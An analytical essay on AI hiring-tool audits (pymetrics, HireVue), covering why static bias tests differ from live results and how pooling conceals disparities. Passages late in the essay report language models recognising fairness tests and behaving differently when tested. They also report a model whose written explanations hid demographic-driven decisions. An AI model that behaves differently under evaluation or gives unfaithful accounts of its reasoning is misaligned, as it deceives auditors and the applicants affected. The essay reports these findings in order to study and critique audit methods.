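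Even for the bias group, the auditors published few results. Brookings points out that they did not disclose specific bias statistics for finished models. They do show the lowest impact ratio at different cutoffs for the one model they could rerun, but they give nothing comparable for the other clients' models, so a reader cannot tell whether a typical model cleared 0.8 by a wide or narrow margin.

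### The HireVue audit

Vendors have also used the word "audit" for much lighter reviews. In April and May 2020, the consultancy ORCAA reviewed one use of HireVue's software, which was in ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored recorded interview answers and games for eight competencies and ranked the candidates. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

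According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the consultants read HireVue's documentation and asked its staff, a client and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the system could fail. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that the consultants did not look at the code or the training data. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had not limited the consultants' access and that their approach focused on how the algorithm affects stakeholders. HireVue's own scientists ran the analyses the consultants requested. The work barely fits the definition of a static audit, because the consultants did not test the algorithm on any data themselves.

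The approach did reveal problems that a test on complete, scored data would miss. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human review because they had too little content to score, and the rate differed by ethnicity. The company traced most of the gap to very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. It then began to score those answers by algorithm. Its historical data also suggested that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment. People who drop out get no score, so an impact ratio calculated from scores leaves them out.

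ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue (2021) quoted this in a press release and called the assessment "a representative use case". ORCAA wrote in its report that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", partly because ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a challenging one. The review did not cover HireVue's custom assessments, which might predict a candidate's job performance, and ORCAA relied on the company's own account of how its fixes were progressing.

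Brookings accuses HireVue of misrepresenting the audit and of requiring a nondisclosure agreement to read the report. HireVue told The Markup that it had made the report publicly available and had specified the scenario in the press release. The release does name the early-career assessment, but the word "representative" contradicts the report.

Ryan Carrier runs ForHumanity, which offers a certification course for AI auditors. He told HR Brew that reports like those on pymetrics and HireVue are "a consulting gig" rather than audits, because the field lacks independent standards and certified practitioners. This seems too harsh on the Northeastern team, which reran a model, tried to defeat the company's checks and published the results. But Carrier is right that no outside standard determined what either team had to examine. Pymetrics and its auditors agreed on the scope of their audit themselves,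 and they left out the results for real applicants.

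## Why live results differ from test results

A model can pass the four-fifths rule in a static audit and fail it for a real job, even if the auditors did everything right. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A static audit produces an impact ratio for one version of a model, at one threshold, on one test population.
2. In live use the model scores a different population, and the employer may also use another threshold or another version.
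3. The impact ratio depends on the population, the threshold and the version.
4. The audit sets no limit on how far these may differ from the test.

The audit does not determine the live ratio. It can still be useful evidence, since a model with a test ratio of 0.96 can drop further in live use before the ratio becomes a concern than a model with 0.81.

A static audit can still support a guarantee about live results if there is a strict enough limit on how far live use can differ from the test. Suppose the test gives selection rates of 50% and 48%, for a ratio of 0.96, and that 95% of each live group matches the test group while the other 5% could be anyone. In the worst case, all the unfamiliar applicants in the first group pass and all those in the second fail. The rates are then 52.5% and 45.6%, and the ratio is still 0.87. If 10% of each group could be anyone, the worst-case rates are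 55% and 43.2%, and the ratio drops to 0.79. A vendor could therefore guarantee a minimum live ratio by showing that at least 95% of each live group would match the test group and that the model and threshold would stay the same. Wilson and colleagues could not establish this for pymetrics because they had no data on who applied for particular jobs.

### A change in who applies

Let $X$ stand for an applicant's features, $f(X)$ for the model's score and $t$ for the threshold. The selection rate of group $g$ is the probability, within that group, that the score passes the threshold:

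$$s_g = \Pr\big(f(X) > t \mid G = g\big).$$

The group's share of all applicants does not appear in this formula, but the mix of people inside the group does matter. Suppose there are only two types of applicant. The model recommends 70% of type 1 and 30% of type 2, whichever group they belong to. If $w_g$ is the share of group $g$ that is type 1, then

$$s_g = 0.7\,w_g + 0.3\,(1 - w_g).$$

In the test set, 50% of group A and 45% of group B are type 1. Among job applicants, the shares are 60% and 30%.

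| Population | Type 1 in group A | Type 1 in group B | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 50% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Live applicants | 60% | 30% | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

The unchanged model treats each type exactly as it did in the test. With 200 applicants in each group, the live gap has a z-value of about 2.4, so this position shows adverse impact.

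Recruiting could easily cause such a change. Type 1 might be recent graduates, and the employer might find most of its group A applicants at a university careers fair and most of its group B applicants through a general job board. A change in recruiting could also have the opposite effect, so that a model that failed the test would pass in live use.

Equal group sizes, like those in pymetrics' bias group, do not fix this mismatch. With 2,000 or even 20,000 people from each group in the test set above, the ratio would still be about 0.96. The auditor would need the right mix of types within each group. Someone who knew each type's share of live applicants in each group could reweight the test results and predict the 0.78, but those shares are unknown until people apply. Real applicants also differ in far more ways than two types can capture.

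Even in an experiment, a difference between groups can come from the applications they were given. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether rewording the instructions to a language model changed how it judged applicants with Black and white names. In one part of the experiment, the two groups of names were on different applications, and the raw results showed a difference of 0.32 against Black names. Comparing the names on the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

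The pymetrics records provide weak evidence that live applicants differ from the vendor's reference population. If a score of 0.5 marks the 50th percentile of that population, about half of a similar group of applicants should score above it, but the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants on average. The evidence is weak partly because Bommasani and colleagues describe the scores as probabilities in one place and as percentiles in another. It also concerns applicants as a whole, and the ratio between groups' selection rates changes only if those rates change by different proportions.

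The adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues found at some live positions is stronger evidence. They used a cutoff of 0.5 throughout, so a stricter cutoff chosen by the employer can't explain it. If the vendor followed its standard process, the models for those positions had ratios of at least 0.8 on the bias group before release, presumably at the same cutoff. The most natural explanation is that the applicants differed from the bias group, but the vendor may instead have made exceptions to its process. The study does not include the models' pre-release ratios, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

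### Thresholds that clients choose

Employers can change the cutoff without changing the model, and the ratio can fall as the cutoff gets stricter. In the earlier example of two groups whose average scores differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the ratio was 0.85 with a cutoff at the 50th percentile and 0.79 at the 70th. It would be 0.76 at the 80th and 0.70 at the 90th.

The ratio doesn't have to fall this way for every model, since real distributions can have different shapes. The one model that Wilson and colleagues could rerun still met the four-fifths rule at a cutoff of 80. But a result at the 50th percentile doesn't show whether a model meets the rule at higher cutoffs, and it may be the only result available. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* presents a July 2025 audit of the same games, which Harver now owns. It lists the percentile bands as a setting that clients can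 change to affect the output, but gives results only for the default 50th percentile. An employer that interviews only "highly recommended" applicants would learn little from these results about its own cutoff.

### Custom models and updates

A vendor's models can differ between clients. Pymetrics had more than 600 active client engagements between January and October 2020. The audit that year covered only its standard process, so an employer with a custom model would need separate evidence.

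Even a standard model can have several live ratios, because it can be used for several positions, each with its own applicants. The records that Bommasani and colleagues analyzed cover 1,746 positions but only 555 models, or about three positions per model. A model has only one test ratio on a given bias group at a given cutoff. If its live ratios at three positions are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, the test ratio can't match all three.

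Models also change over time. The clearest evidence concerns language models, which employers and vendors can use to read résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real job postings. The candidates in each pair were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name, and the models answered yes or no to a phone screen. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favored Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favored white names, and one of Meta's favored Black names by 3.01 points.

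Only one model was from 2023, so this is thin evidence about how models of that period behaved in general, but it is good evidence that replacing one model with another can reverse an audit's result. Whether the gap matters under the four-fifths rule depends on the share of candidates who pass the screen. A gap of 2.12 points gives a ratio of 0.96 if half of the candidates with white names advance, but 0.79, just below the rule's threshold of 0.8, if only 10% do.

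Vendors know about the problem. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, argue in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) that companies retrain and redeploy their matching software too often for audits with handmade résumés to keep up. They propose having language models write the test résumés, which would make it cheap to repeat the audit after each update. This would address new versions of the software, but not a change in who applies.

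Eightfold's *Responsible AI*, a statement by a vendor of software that matches people to jobs, acknowledges that a model that is fair at release can drift because live data may differ from the training data. To watch for this, Eightfold's engineers track the median match probability across live positions, which they expect to stay roughly flat, and regularly rerun live models on curated datasets. Neither check would necessarily catch the shift in the worked example. If the groups are equal in size, the overall selection rate in that example falls from 49% to 48%, so a monitor that ignores group membership would show almost no change. Rerunning the model on the old test set would give 0.96 again. Eightfold also has dashboards that show bias metrics at different levels of detail, and these could reveal the problem if they cover the right position and include the applicants' groups.

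### What recruiters do with a recommendation

Recruiters can reduce, preserve or enlarge a disparity in the model's recommendations. In the live pool above, the model recommends 54% of group A and 42% of group B. Suppose recruiters interview 20% of the people it recommends in each group and nobody else. The interview rates are 10.8% and 8.4%, and the ratio is still 0.78. If they also interview 5% of the people it does not recommend in each group, the rates become 13.1% and 11.3%, and the ratio rises to 0.86. If they make these exceptions only for group A, the ratio falls to 0.64.

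All three patterns are plausible. Deference is likely where applications run into the thousands. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites an experiment with résumés in which biased recommendations from a language model changed reviewers' decisions. Employers therefore can't rely on human review to remove a bias in the software. Exceptions also happen, as in the job-test study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, but that study measured the quality of hires and doesn't show which groups benefited.

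Evidence is mixed on how combining algorithmic recommendations with human judgment affects fairness. Bommasani and colleagues cite some work in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less traditional candidates, and other work in which people who used such recommendations discriminated more than people judging alone. The pymetrics records stop at the recommendation, so this uncertainty applies to their own study as well as to static audits. It matters less for people the software did not recommend, if employers did reject nearly all of them.

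### Language models that read résumés

Researchers have shown directly that test results for résumé screening by language models can fail to carry over to more realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with the usual kind of test, in which they gave models real IT résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate. In this simple setting, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

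The researchers then added details that a real employer might include. With Meta's name, location and published culture statement in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 percentage points to 11. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason step by step before answering, but it returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that instruction, so the researchers used an older Claude model there.) The largest gaps in interview rates were about 12 points. A gap of that size breaches the four-fifths rule whenever the favored group's rate is below 60%.

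These gaps favored Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's statement caused the gaps, but they stayed about the same when it was removed. The models' written reasoning did not help identify the cause. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

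The experiments still differed from real hiring, since the prompts typically had no detailed job description. The models tested are also several generations old now, and newer ones may do better. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models released later, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates overall, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

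This is encouraging, but it does not settle whether context still matters, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias with simple prompts. Finding out whether the newer models have the same weakness would require repeating the test with company details and a strict quota. Roy and colleagues sensibly treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system, including its prompts, screening rules and output format, rather than of the language model alone.

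Models can also often tell when they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under names from four racial groups, the models always ranked them equal. The models identified a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when asked in an open question what the request was for. This doesn't prove that they hid a preference, since they also ranked identical applications equal when only a hobby or a neighborhood differed. But real applicants are never identical, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would rank them. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications, the models volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the ties disappeared.

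The design of a test can also create a disparity that live use might not have. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, had nine models compare pairs of résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. When the models had to pick a winner, they mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and the ratio of selection rates against an Anglo comparison group was 0.39. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs a tie, and the disparity disappeared. An employer that saw only the forced-choice result might have rejected these models because of a flaw in the test.

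### What counterfactual résumé tests miss

Most of these experiments are counterfactual tests, which change a name or another demographic signal and keep the qualifications the same. They are the best way to find out whether a model reacts to the signal itself. But they leave out the kind of difference that drove the worked example. Write $q_g(x)$ for the probability that the model advances résumé $x$ when it carries a name from group $g$. The live gap between groups A and B then splits into two parts:

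$$s_A - s_B = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[q_A(X) - q_B(X)\big]}_{\text{same résumés, different names}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[q_B(X)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{B}\big[q_B(X)\big]}_{\text{different résumés, same name}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average over the résumés that group A really submits, and $\mathbb{E}_B$ is the average over group B's. A counterfactual test estimates the effect of the name on the testers' résumés rather than the applicants', and it excludes the effect of different résumés by design. Yashwant and colleagues present this as a strength of their method, in which qualifications and demographic signals "never covary by construction", and it is a strength for isolating the effect of a name. Among real applicants, though, the two often do vary together. In the worked example the name has no effect, so a counterfactual test would find no difference between the groups,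 and the whole live gap of 12 points comes from who applied.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested a counterfactual audit on a public US census dataset of real people, though not job applicants. He treated an income above $50,000 as the favorable outcome, which 30.4% of the men and 10.9% of the women had. He scored each person, changed sex, race and an age indicator to the values of the favored groups, and scored the person again. Correcting the decisions that changed raised the impact ratio substantially but did not bring it to parity. The features he had counted as merit, such as education and weekly working hours, were still correlated with group membership. The method also can't detect the influence of a stand-in for race or sex that the auditor has not listed.

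Details that stand in for race or ethnicity are easy to overlook in a résumé. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network, models favored candidates linked to historically Black colleges. Chen and Xiao gave every résumé the same entry for languages, and models still identified the candidate's ethnic or cultural background from the descriptions of activities and interests about 76% of the time. In that experiment, the candidate's background made almost no difference to the scores, with a common effect of less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. A model can therefore infer a candidate's background without using it much, so an auditor has to test both whether the model can infer it and whether it affects the scores.

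### Back-testing as a reply

A vendor can argue that none of this matters much if it also back-tests its models and replaces any that fail, as pymetrics says it does. Wilson and colleagues called the practice "a reasonable mitigation". In principle it deals with the central problem, because a back-test uses the real applicants and the version in use, and the vendor can run it at the client's own threshold. A vendor that back-tests every position no longer has to assume that the bias group resembles the applicants.

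But by the time a back-test shows a ratio of 0.78, the employer has probably rejected many of the applicants it counts, and a new model does not reopen their applications. How soon the vendor finds the problem depends on how often it tests. The paper on the 2020 audit describes pymetrics' testing after release as continuous in one passage and annual in another. The replacement model is also trained to be fair on past applicants, and the next applicants may again differ from them.

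Missing data and small numbers limit what a back-test can detect. If an employer does not let the vendor ask applicants about race, the vendor may have nothing to test. Even with good data, a position may have too few applicants for a disparity to be statistically significant. Suppose a position draws the average 2,404 applications, and the shares of applicants who report being Black or white match those in the whole dataset. The position would have about 86 Black and 342 white applicants. If their selection rates are 42% and 54%, the z-value is about 2.0, which is barely significant. At a position half that size, the same disparity would not be significant. The vendor could pool positions that share a model to get larger numbers, but then a good ratio at one position can hide a bad one at another.

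Pymetrics may have found adverse impact itself in some of the positions in the 2026 study and replaced their models. The records would still contain the earlier recommendations, so the adverse impact in the study does not prove that pymetrics failed to back-test. The study does not report which models pymetrics withdrew or why. It does show that the checks before and after release, taken together, did not prevent adverse impact on applicants.

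Outsiders can't check much more than this. The 2020 audit left out back-testing, so readers can't tell how many models failed later, how quickly pymetrics noticed or what happened to the applicants. The 2025 audit uses data from live recruitment, but Harver ran the tests itself. The auditor, BABL AI, inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed staff and observed some of the procedures. The published ratios combine all positions, so readers can't tell from them whether a particular model passed. Eightfold acknowledges that external audits exist "because internal testing has blind spots".

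The most direct evidence would be a comparison of test and live ratios for the same model at the same threshold, but no one seems to have published one for pymetrics or any other hiring vendor. Wilson and colleagues published test ratios for one model, and pymetrics' researchers have separately published ratios for live applicants. It is therefore unknown whether a typical live ratio falls 0.02 or 0.2 below the test ratio, or whether it falls at all.

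The comparison should not be technically hard. For the 2026 study, pymetrics ran a sample of past applicants through 495 of its models, which means that many old models still work. The vendor could run each one on its original bias group and on the applicants for every position it served, first at the 50th percentile and then at the client's own cutoff. Differences between the bias group's results and the applicants' results at the 50th percentile would measure the effect of who applied, and the further change at the client's cutoff would measure the effect of the cutoff. An outsider would need the models, the bias groups and the live records, all of which belong to the vendor.

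## Results by position and pooled results

Live records cover the real applicants, but pooling them across positions can hide adverse impact. Suppose a vendor's model screens applicants for one position at a bank and one at a warehouse. At the bank, it recommends 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. At the warehouse, it recommends 40 of 100 from group A and 60 of 100 from group B. Both positions have an impact ratio of 0.67 and a z-value of about 2.8, so the bank's position shows adverse impact against group B and the warehouse's against group A. But if the vendor pools the two positions, each group has 100 recommendations from 200 applications, and the impact ratio is 1.

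### How pooling hides and creates disparities

Pooling can also hide disparities that all run in the same direction. Suppose the vendor serves the bank and nine other employers, and at each of the nine the model recommends 55 of 100 applicants from group A and 52 of 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.95. When the bank's results are pooled with these, the selection rates are 55.5% and 50.8%, and the ratio is 0.92. The vendor could truthfully report that its pooled results meet the four-fifths rule, even though the bank's ratio is 0.67.

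Pooling can also produce a disparity solely because of where people applied, even when no position shows one. Suppose the bank recommends 30% of applicants from each group and the warehouse recommends 70% from each. If 150 of 200 applicants from group A apply to the warehouse, 150 of 200 from group B apply to the bank, and the rest of each group apply to the other position, the pooled rates are 60% for group A and 40% for group B, a ratio of 0.67.

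Bommasani and colleagues argue that relying on a pooled ratio is at best an incomplete reading of the Uniform Guidelines, which the agencies wrote to identify discrimination by a single employer. This seems right, since a bank can't defend its own hiring results by pointing to those of another company's warehouse. An employer that sees only pooled figures also learns almost nothing about the results for its own jobs. In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Sarah Bana advises employers to include in their vendor contracts a right to selection rates by position and demographic group.

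Pooling is useful when each position has few applicants. If a position recommends 15 of 25 applicants from group A and 11 of 25 from group B, the ratio is 0.73 but z is only 1.1. Twenty such positions together have a z-value of about 5, which is strong evidence of a gap even though the evidence from any single position is weak. The Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard method, is a safer way to combine positions because it compares the groups within each position before adding up the gaps. This avoids the error caused by different application patterns, but gaps in opposite directions still cancel.

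### What the vendor reported about live applicants

Before the 2026 study, pymetrics' own researchers had published impact ratios for live applicants. The ratios covered 60 models that the company built for 26 North American employers over 18 months in 2019 and 2020. The models scored about 400,000 candidates, and a score above the 50th percentile counted as a recommendation. The average ratio of Black to white selection rates was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average was 0.97 for Hispanic to white candidates and 0.98 for women to men. The researchers concluded that building models to limit disparate impact works in practice.

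To get these results, pymetrics's researchers calculated a ratio for each model and then averaged the ratios, giving more weight to models with more minority candidates. Bommasani and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the results as aggregates across all applications, regardless of position or employer. Lichtenberg (2026) makes the same mistake in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, writing that pymetrics pooled all its applicants and outcomes. Calculating a ratio for each model avoids the problem of different application patterns. But the researchers published only averages, overall and by type of job, so a bad ratio at one position is about as hard to detect as it would be in pooled results.

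(On their project page, Bommasani and colleagues link the claim about pooling to the 2020 audit by Wilson and colleagues. That audit did not pool live results, since it had none.)

The standard deviation gives some idea of what the average conceals. If the ratios followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.10, about 10% of them would be below 0.8. The researchers left out models for which a group made up less than 2% of candidates, so the Black–white comparison covers 52 models, and 10% would be about five. But the same mean and standard deviation would also fit 26 models at 0.83 and 26 at 1.03, none of which breaks the four-fifths rule. (A ratio above 1 is possible here because the comparison is always with white candidates, even where Black candidates did better.)

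Some of the spread is also due to chance. The average model scored 7,000 candidates. If 2% of them were Black, that would be 140 people, and chance alone would give the ratio a standard deviation of about 0.08. So nobody can tell from the published figures whether any model had adverse impact, though the figures do show that an average of 0.93 was no reason to assume that none did.

### The 2026 results by position

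The overall selection rates in the 2026 study were 58.3% for white applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. Dividing by the white rate gives pooled ratios of 0.97 for Hispanic, 0.91 for Asian and 0.90 for Black applicants, so the vendor as a whole meets the four-fifths rule. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), an audit of the vendor's 2022 data for New York City, has almost the same pooled ratios, at 0.917 for Asian and 0.915 for Black applicants.

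Bommasani and colleagues also give lower "aggregate" impact ratios of 0.870 for Asian applicants and 0.839 for Black applicants. These appear to be averages of the ratios at individual positions rather than pooled ratios, because the ratio for white applicants is 0.962, and in a pooled calculation the group with the highest selection rate would have a ratio of exactly 1.

Each position's ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of whichever group did best there, so it can never exceed 1. If two groups of 20 people have the same underlying selection rate of 58%, one will usually come out ahead by luck, and each group's ratio will average about 0.9 over many such positions. The Black average of 0.839 is therefore not directly comparable with the company's 0.93. Dividing it by the white average of 0.962 gives a rough Black–white ratio of 0.87, closer to the company's result but still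 lower.

The main results come from testing each position separately. The table gives these results before and after correcting for the large number of tests, and its last two columns use the corrected results.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Applications to affected positions | Shortfall in recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) | 39,986 (25.87%) | 11,513 |
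| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) | 115,317 (14.74%) | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) | 2,081 (1.56%) | 647 |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) | 5,232 (0.82%) | 1,519 |

The percentages of positions are based on those with enough data to test, not on all 1,746 in the records. Lichtenberg writes that 10.62% of the jobs in the dataset had an adverse impact on Black applicants, but the 82 positions where this happened are 4.7% of the dataset. Nobody knows how many of the 974 positions without enough data would have failed a test.

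Of the applications from Black and Asian applicants, 26% and 15% respectively went to affected positions. Stanford HAI reports these figures as shares of applicants, but the shares of applicants who applied to at least one such position are higher, at 30.70% and 18.53%.

The affected positions made up about a tenth of those tested but received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications, because they were large. They drew an average of 488 applications from Black applicants, compared with at most 166 at the other tested positions. This is partly because the test detects a disparity more easily in a large group. The impact was also concentrated among the affected positions, since just under a quarter of them seem to account for 80% of the applications they received from Black applicants.

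### How large the disparities were

The shortfall is the number of extra applications from a group that the models would have recommended at the affected positions if they had recommended that group at the same rate as the group with the highest rate. It totals about 40,800 for Black and Asian applicants combined. HR Dive notes that Asian applicants had the largest shortfall but also submitted about five times as many applications as Black applicants. The shortfall was 7.45% of all applications from Black applicants and 3.75% of all applications from Asian applicants.

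Dividing the shortfall by the number of applications to affected positions gives the average gap in selection rates there, which is 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants. These gaps are too large for the finding to depend mainly on positions that narrowly missed the threshold. A gap of 29 points would mean an impact ratio of 0.59 if the most selected group had a rate of 70%, and only 0.71 even if that rate were 100%.

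The shortfall does not measure lost jobs or interviews, because an employer with ten interview slots still has ten if the software recommends more people.

### Whether opposite disparities cancel out

In her interview with Smith, Bana described a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. "That's roughly the pattern we found," she said. The published figures support this only loosely. If strong reversals were common, white applicants would face adverse impact at many positions, but they faced it at only 4 of 877. Black applicants also had a lower average ratio than white applicants in every occupational group that Bommasani and colleagues list.

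The example of the bank and nine other employers is a closer match, because large disparities at some positions are diluted by small ones at many others. Some disparities probably also cancel out. The shortfall at the 82 affected positions is 7.45% of all Black applicants' applications, more than the overall gap of 5.8 points between Black and white selection rates. This suggests that Black applicants did relatively better at some other positions, or more often applied to positions that recommend a high share of everyone.

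Grouping positions by occupation also hides most of the disparities. The average ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants, based on eight positions, and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on ten. In computer and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although 8 of the 48 tested positions showed adverse impact. In sales, only 2 of 64 did. These comparisons are incomplete because more than half of the tested positions have no occupation code.

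### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Tests of 772 positions will produce some large gaps by chance. If only two groups applied to each position and their underlying rates were always equal, a given group would have a significantly lower rate at about 2.5% of positions, or about 19. The four-fifths rule would exclude some of these.

Bommasani and colleagues deal with this through the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For each position, they need the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the underlying rates were equal. The procedure ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

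$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,\alpha,$$

where $i$ is its place in the ranking and $\alpha$ is 0.05. That result and all those ranked before it count as significant. For the 82nd of 772 results, the limit is 82/772 × 0.05, or 0.0053, which corresponds to a z-value of about 2.8 instead of the usual 1.96. The correction is meant to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5% at most, which would be about four of the 82 positions.

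This bound may be somewhat optimistic because the comparison group is whichever group did best at that position, possibly in part by luck. With four groups of equal size and equal underlying rates, a given group would fall significantly behind the best one about 6% of the time rather than 2.5%. The researchers do not describe an adjustment for this.

Chance is still a poor explanation for most of the findings about Black applicants. The data include almost as many Hispanic applicants, so chance should affect their results to a similar degree. But after the correction, only 6 of the 46 findings of adverse impact against Hispanic applicants remained, compared with 82 of the 136 for Black applicants.

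The researchers suggest that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC may choose to investigate particular employers. This argument is good if the agency picks an employer for another reason, such as a complaint, and then tests one position, but weak if the agency searches hundreds of positions for the worst ratios, because it then runs the same risk of false alarms as the researchers did.

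### Small groups and missing race data

The minimum of 30 applicants applies to everyone who reported a race, not to each group, so the 772 positions could include one with 29 white applicants and one Black applicant. If the model recommends 17 of the white applicants and not the Black applicant, the impact ratio is 0 but z is only 1.2. Such a position can hardly ever show adverse impact, however the model treats Black applicants, so the share of tested positions with a real disparity could be well above 10.62%.

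The z-test is also less accurate for small groups, because it relies on an approximation that works best with large numbers. For its audit, BABL AI required Fisher's exact test, which does not need that approximation, for samples of fewer than 30. Bommasani and colleagues describe only the z-test. The choice of test matters little for the affected positions with hundreds of Black applicants, but it could change the result for a few small ones.

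The company's own study suggests that missing race data, which seem a more serious objection, are less of a problem within a position than the overall figure implies. Race is not recorded for 60% of applicants, and the ratios could be wrong if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Candidates in the study could state their race in a voluntary survey after the games, and on average 85% responded. If the response rate was similar elsewhere, only about 47% of applicants in the 2026 data had the chance to answer, and most of the missing data come from employers that did not let pymetrics ask.

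A nonresponse rate of 15% would rarely be enough to account for a large disparity. Suppose 100 people from group B apply, 85 report their race and the model recommends 34 of those 85, or 40%. Group A's rate is 60%, so the ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.67. If group A's rate stayed the same, the model would have to recommend 14 of the 15 people who did not answer to raise the ratio to 0.8. If it recommended all 15, group B's rate would be 49% and the ratio 0.82.

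### Race and gender combined

The researchers found little adverse impact by gender alone. After the correction, 17 positions (1.75% of those tested) showed it against women and one against men.

They also tested combinations of race and gender, which the 2020 audit had left out. Adverse impact against Black women appeared at 56 positions, or 8.48% of those tested, and against Black men at 71 positions, or 9.67%. The shares were 6.70% for Asian women and 5.23% for Asian men.

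These shares resemble the results for race alone, but the affected positions received a much larger part of the applications. They received 43.84% of Black women's applications and 35.43% of Black men's, and about half of all Black women in the data applied to at least one of them. Each group is now compared with the group that has the highest selection rate among up to eight groups instead of four. That rate tends to be higher when there are more groups, so more gaps count as adverse impact. The results therefore do not prove that combining race and gender reveals a further disadvantage.

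Black women and Black men had nearly the same results. The overall selection rates were 53.0% for the women and 52.0% for the men, and the average impact ratios were 0.803 and 0.808. These figures fit well with the researchers' interpretation that the disparities follow race regardless of the applicant's gender.

### Applicants outside the United States

US law probably covers only some of the affected positions. About 55% of the employers are in North America, 25% are in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 17% are in the Asia-Pacific region. London is the most common city among applicants, and India is the most common country after the United States.

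International pools also make the racial categories harder to interpret. Applicants chose from US census-style categories, which may not fit how people outside the US describe themselves. "Asian" covers a software developer in Bangalore as well as one in Chicago. If both apply to the same position along with white applicants from the US, a gap between Asian and white applicants may partly reflect differences between countries. The results for Black applicants could have the same problem.

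Bommasani and colleagues do not report results for US jobs alone. Repeating the analysis for North American employers would be a useful first check, because 97% of the employers have a known region. The company's earlier study has a similar but smaller weakness. Bana told Smith that previous research drew on far fewer positions and that some were overseas.

### Whether the employers could justify the disparities

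An employer could accept these figures and still argue that the games measure skills the job requires. The 2026 study has no evidence for or against this defense. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* describes a way to adjust for real differences between people. The method needs data on outcomes, such as how well people did the job, and the pymetrics records don't include any.

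Industrial psychologists, who design and validate employment tests, would want this evidence before judging the tool. *I-O Psychology at a Crossroads*, from their professional society, SIOP, presents validation as the way to check whether an AI tool predicts important job outcomes. Pymetrics' researchers trained each model on 80% of an employer's successful employees and checked whether it recognized the other 20%. They acknowledge that future work should test whether the models predict performance after hiring. That would be stronger evidence than recognizing people who resemble the current staff, especially if the staff are mostly from one group.

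Bana suspects this is part of the cause. She offered Smith two guesses, that the employees who serve as examples probably aren't very diverse and that behavior in the games may act as a proxy for race. In the balloon game, for instance, someone living at the poverty line may show a different tolerance for risk.

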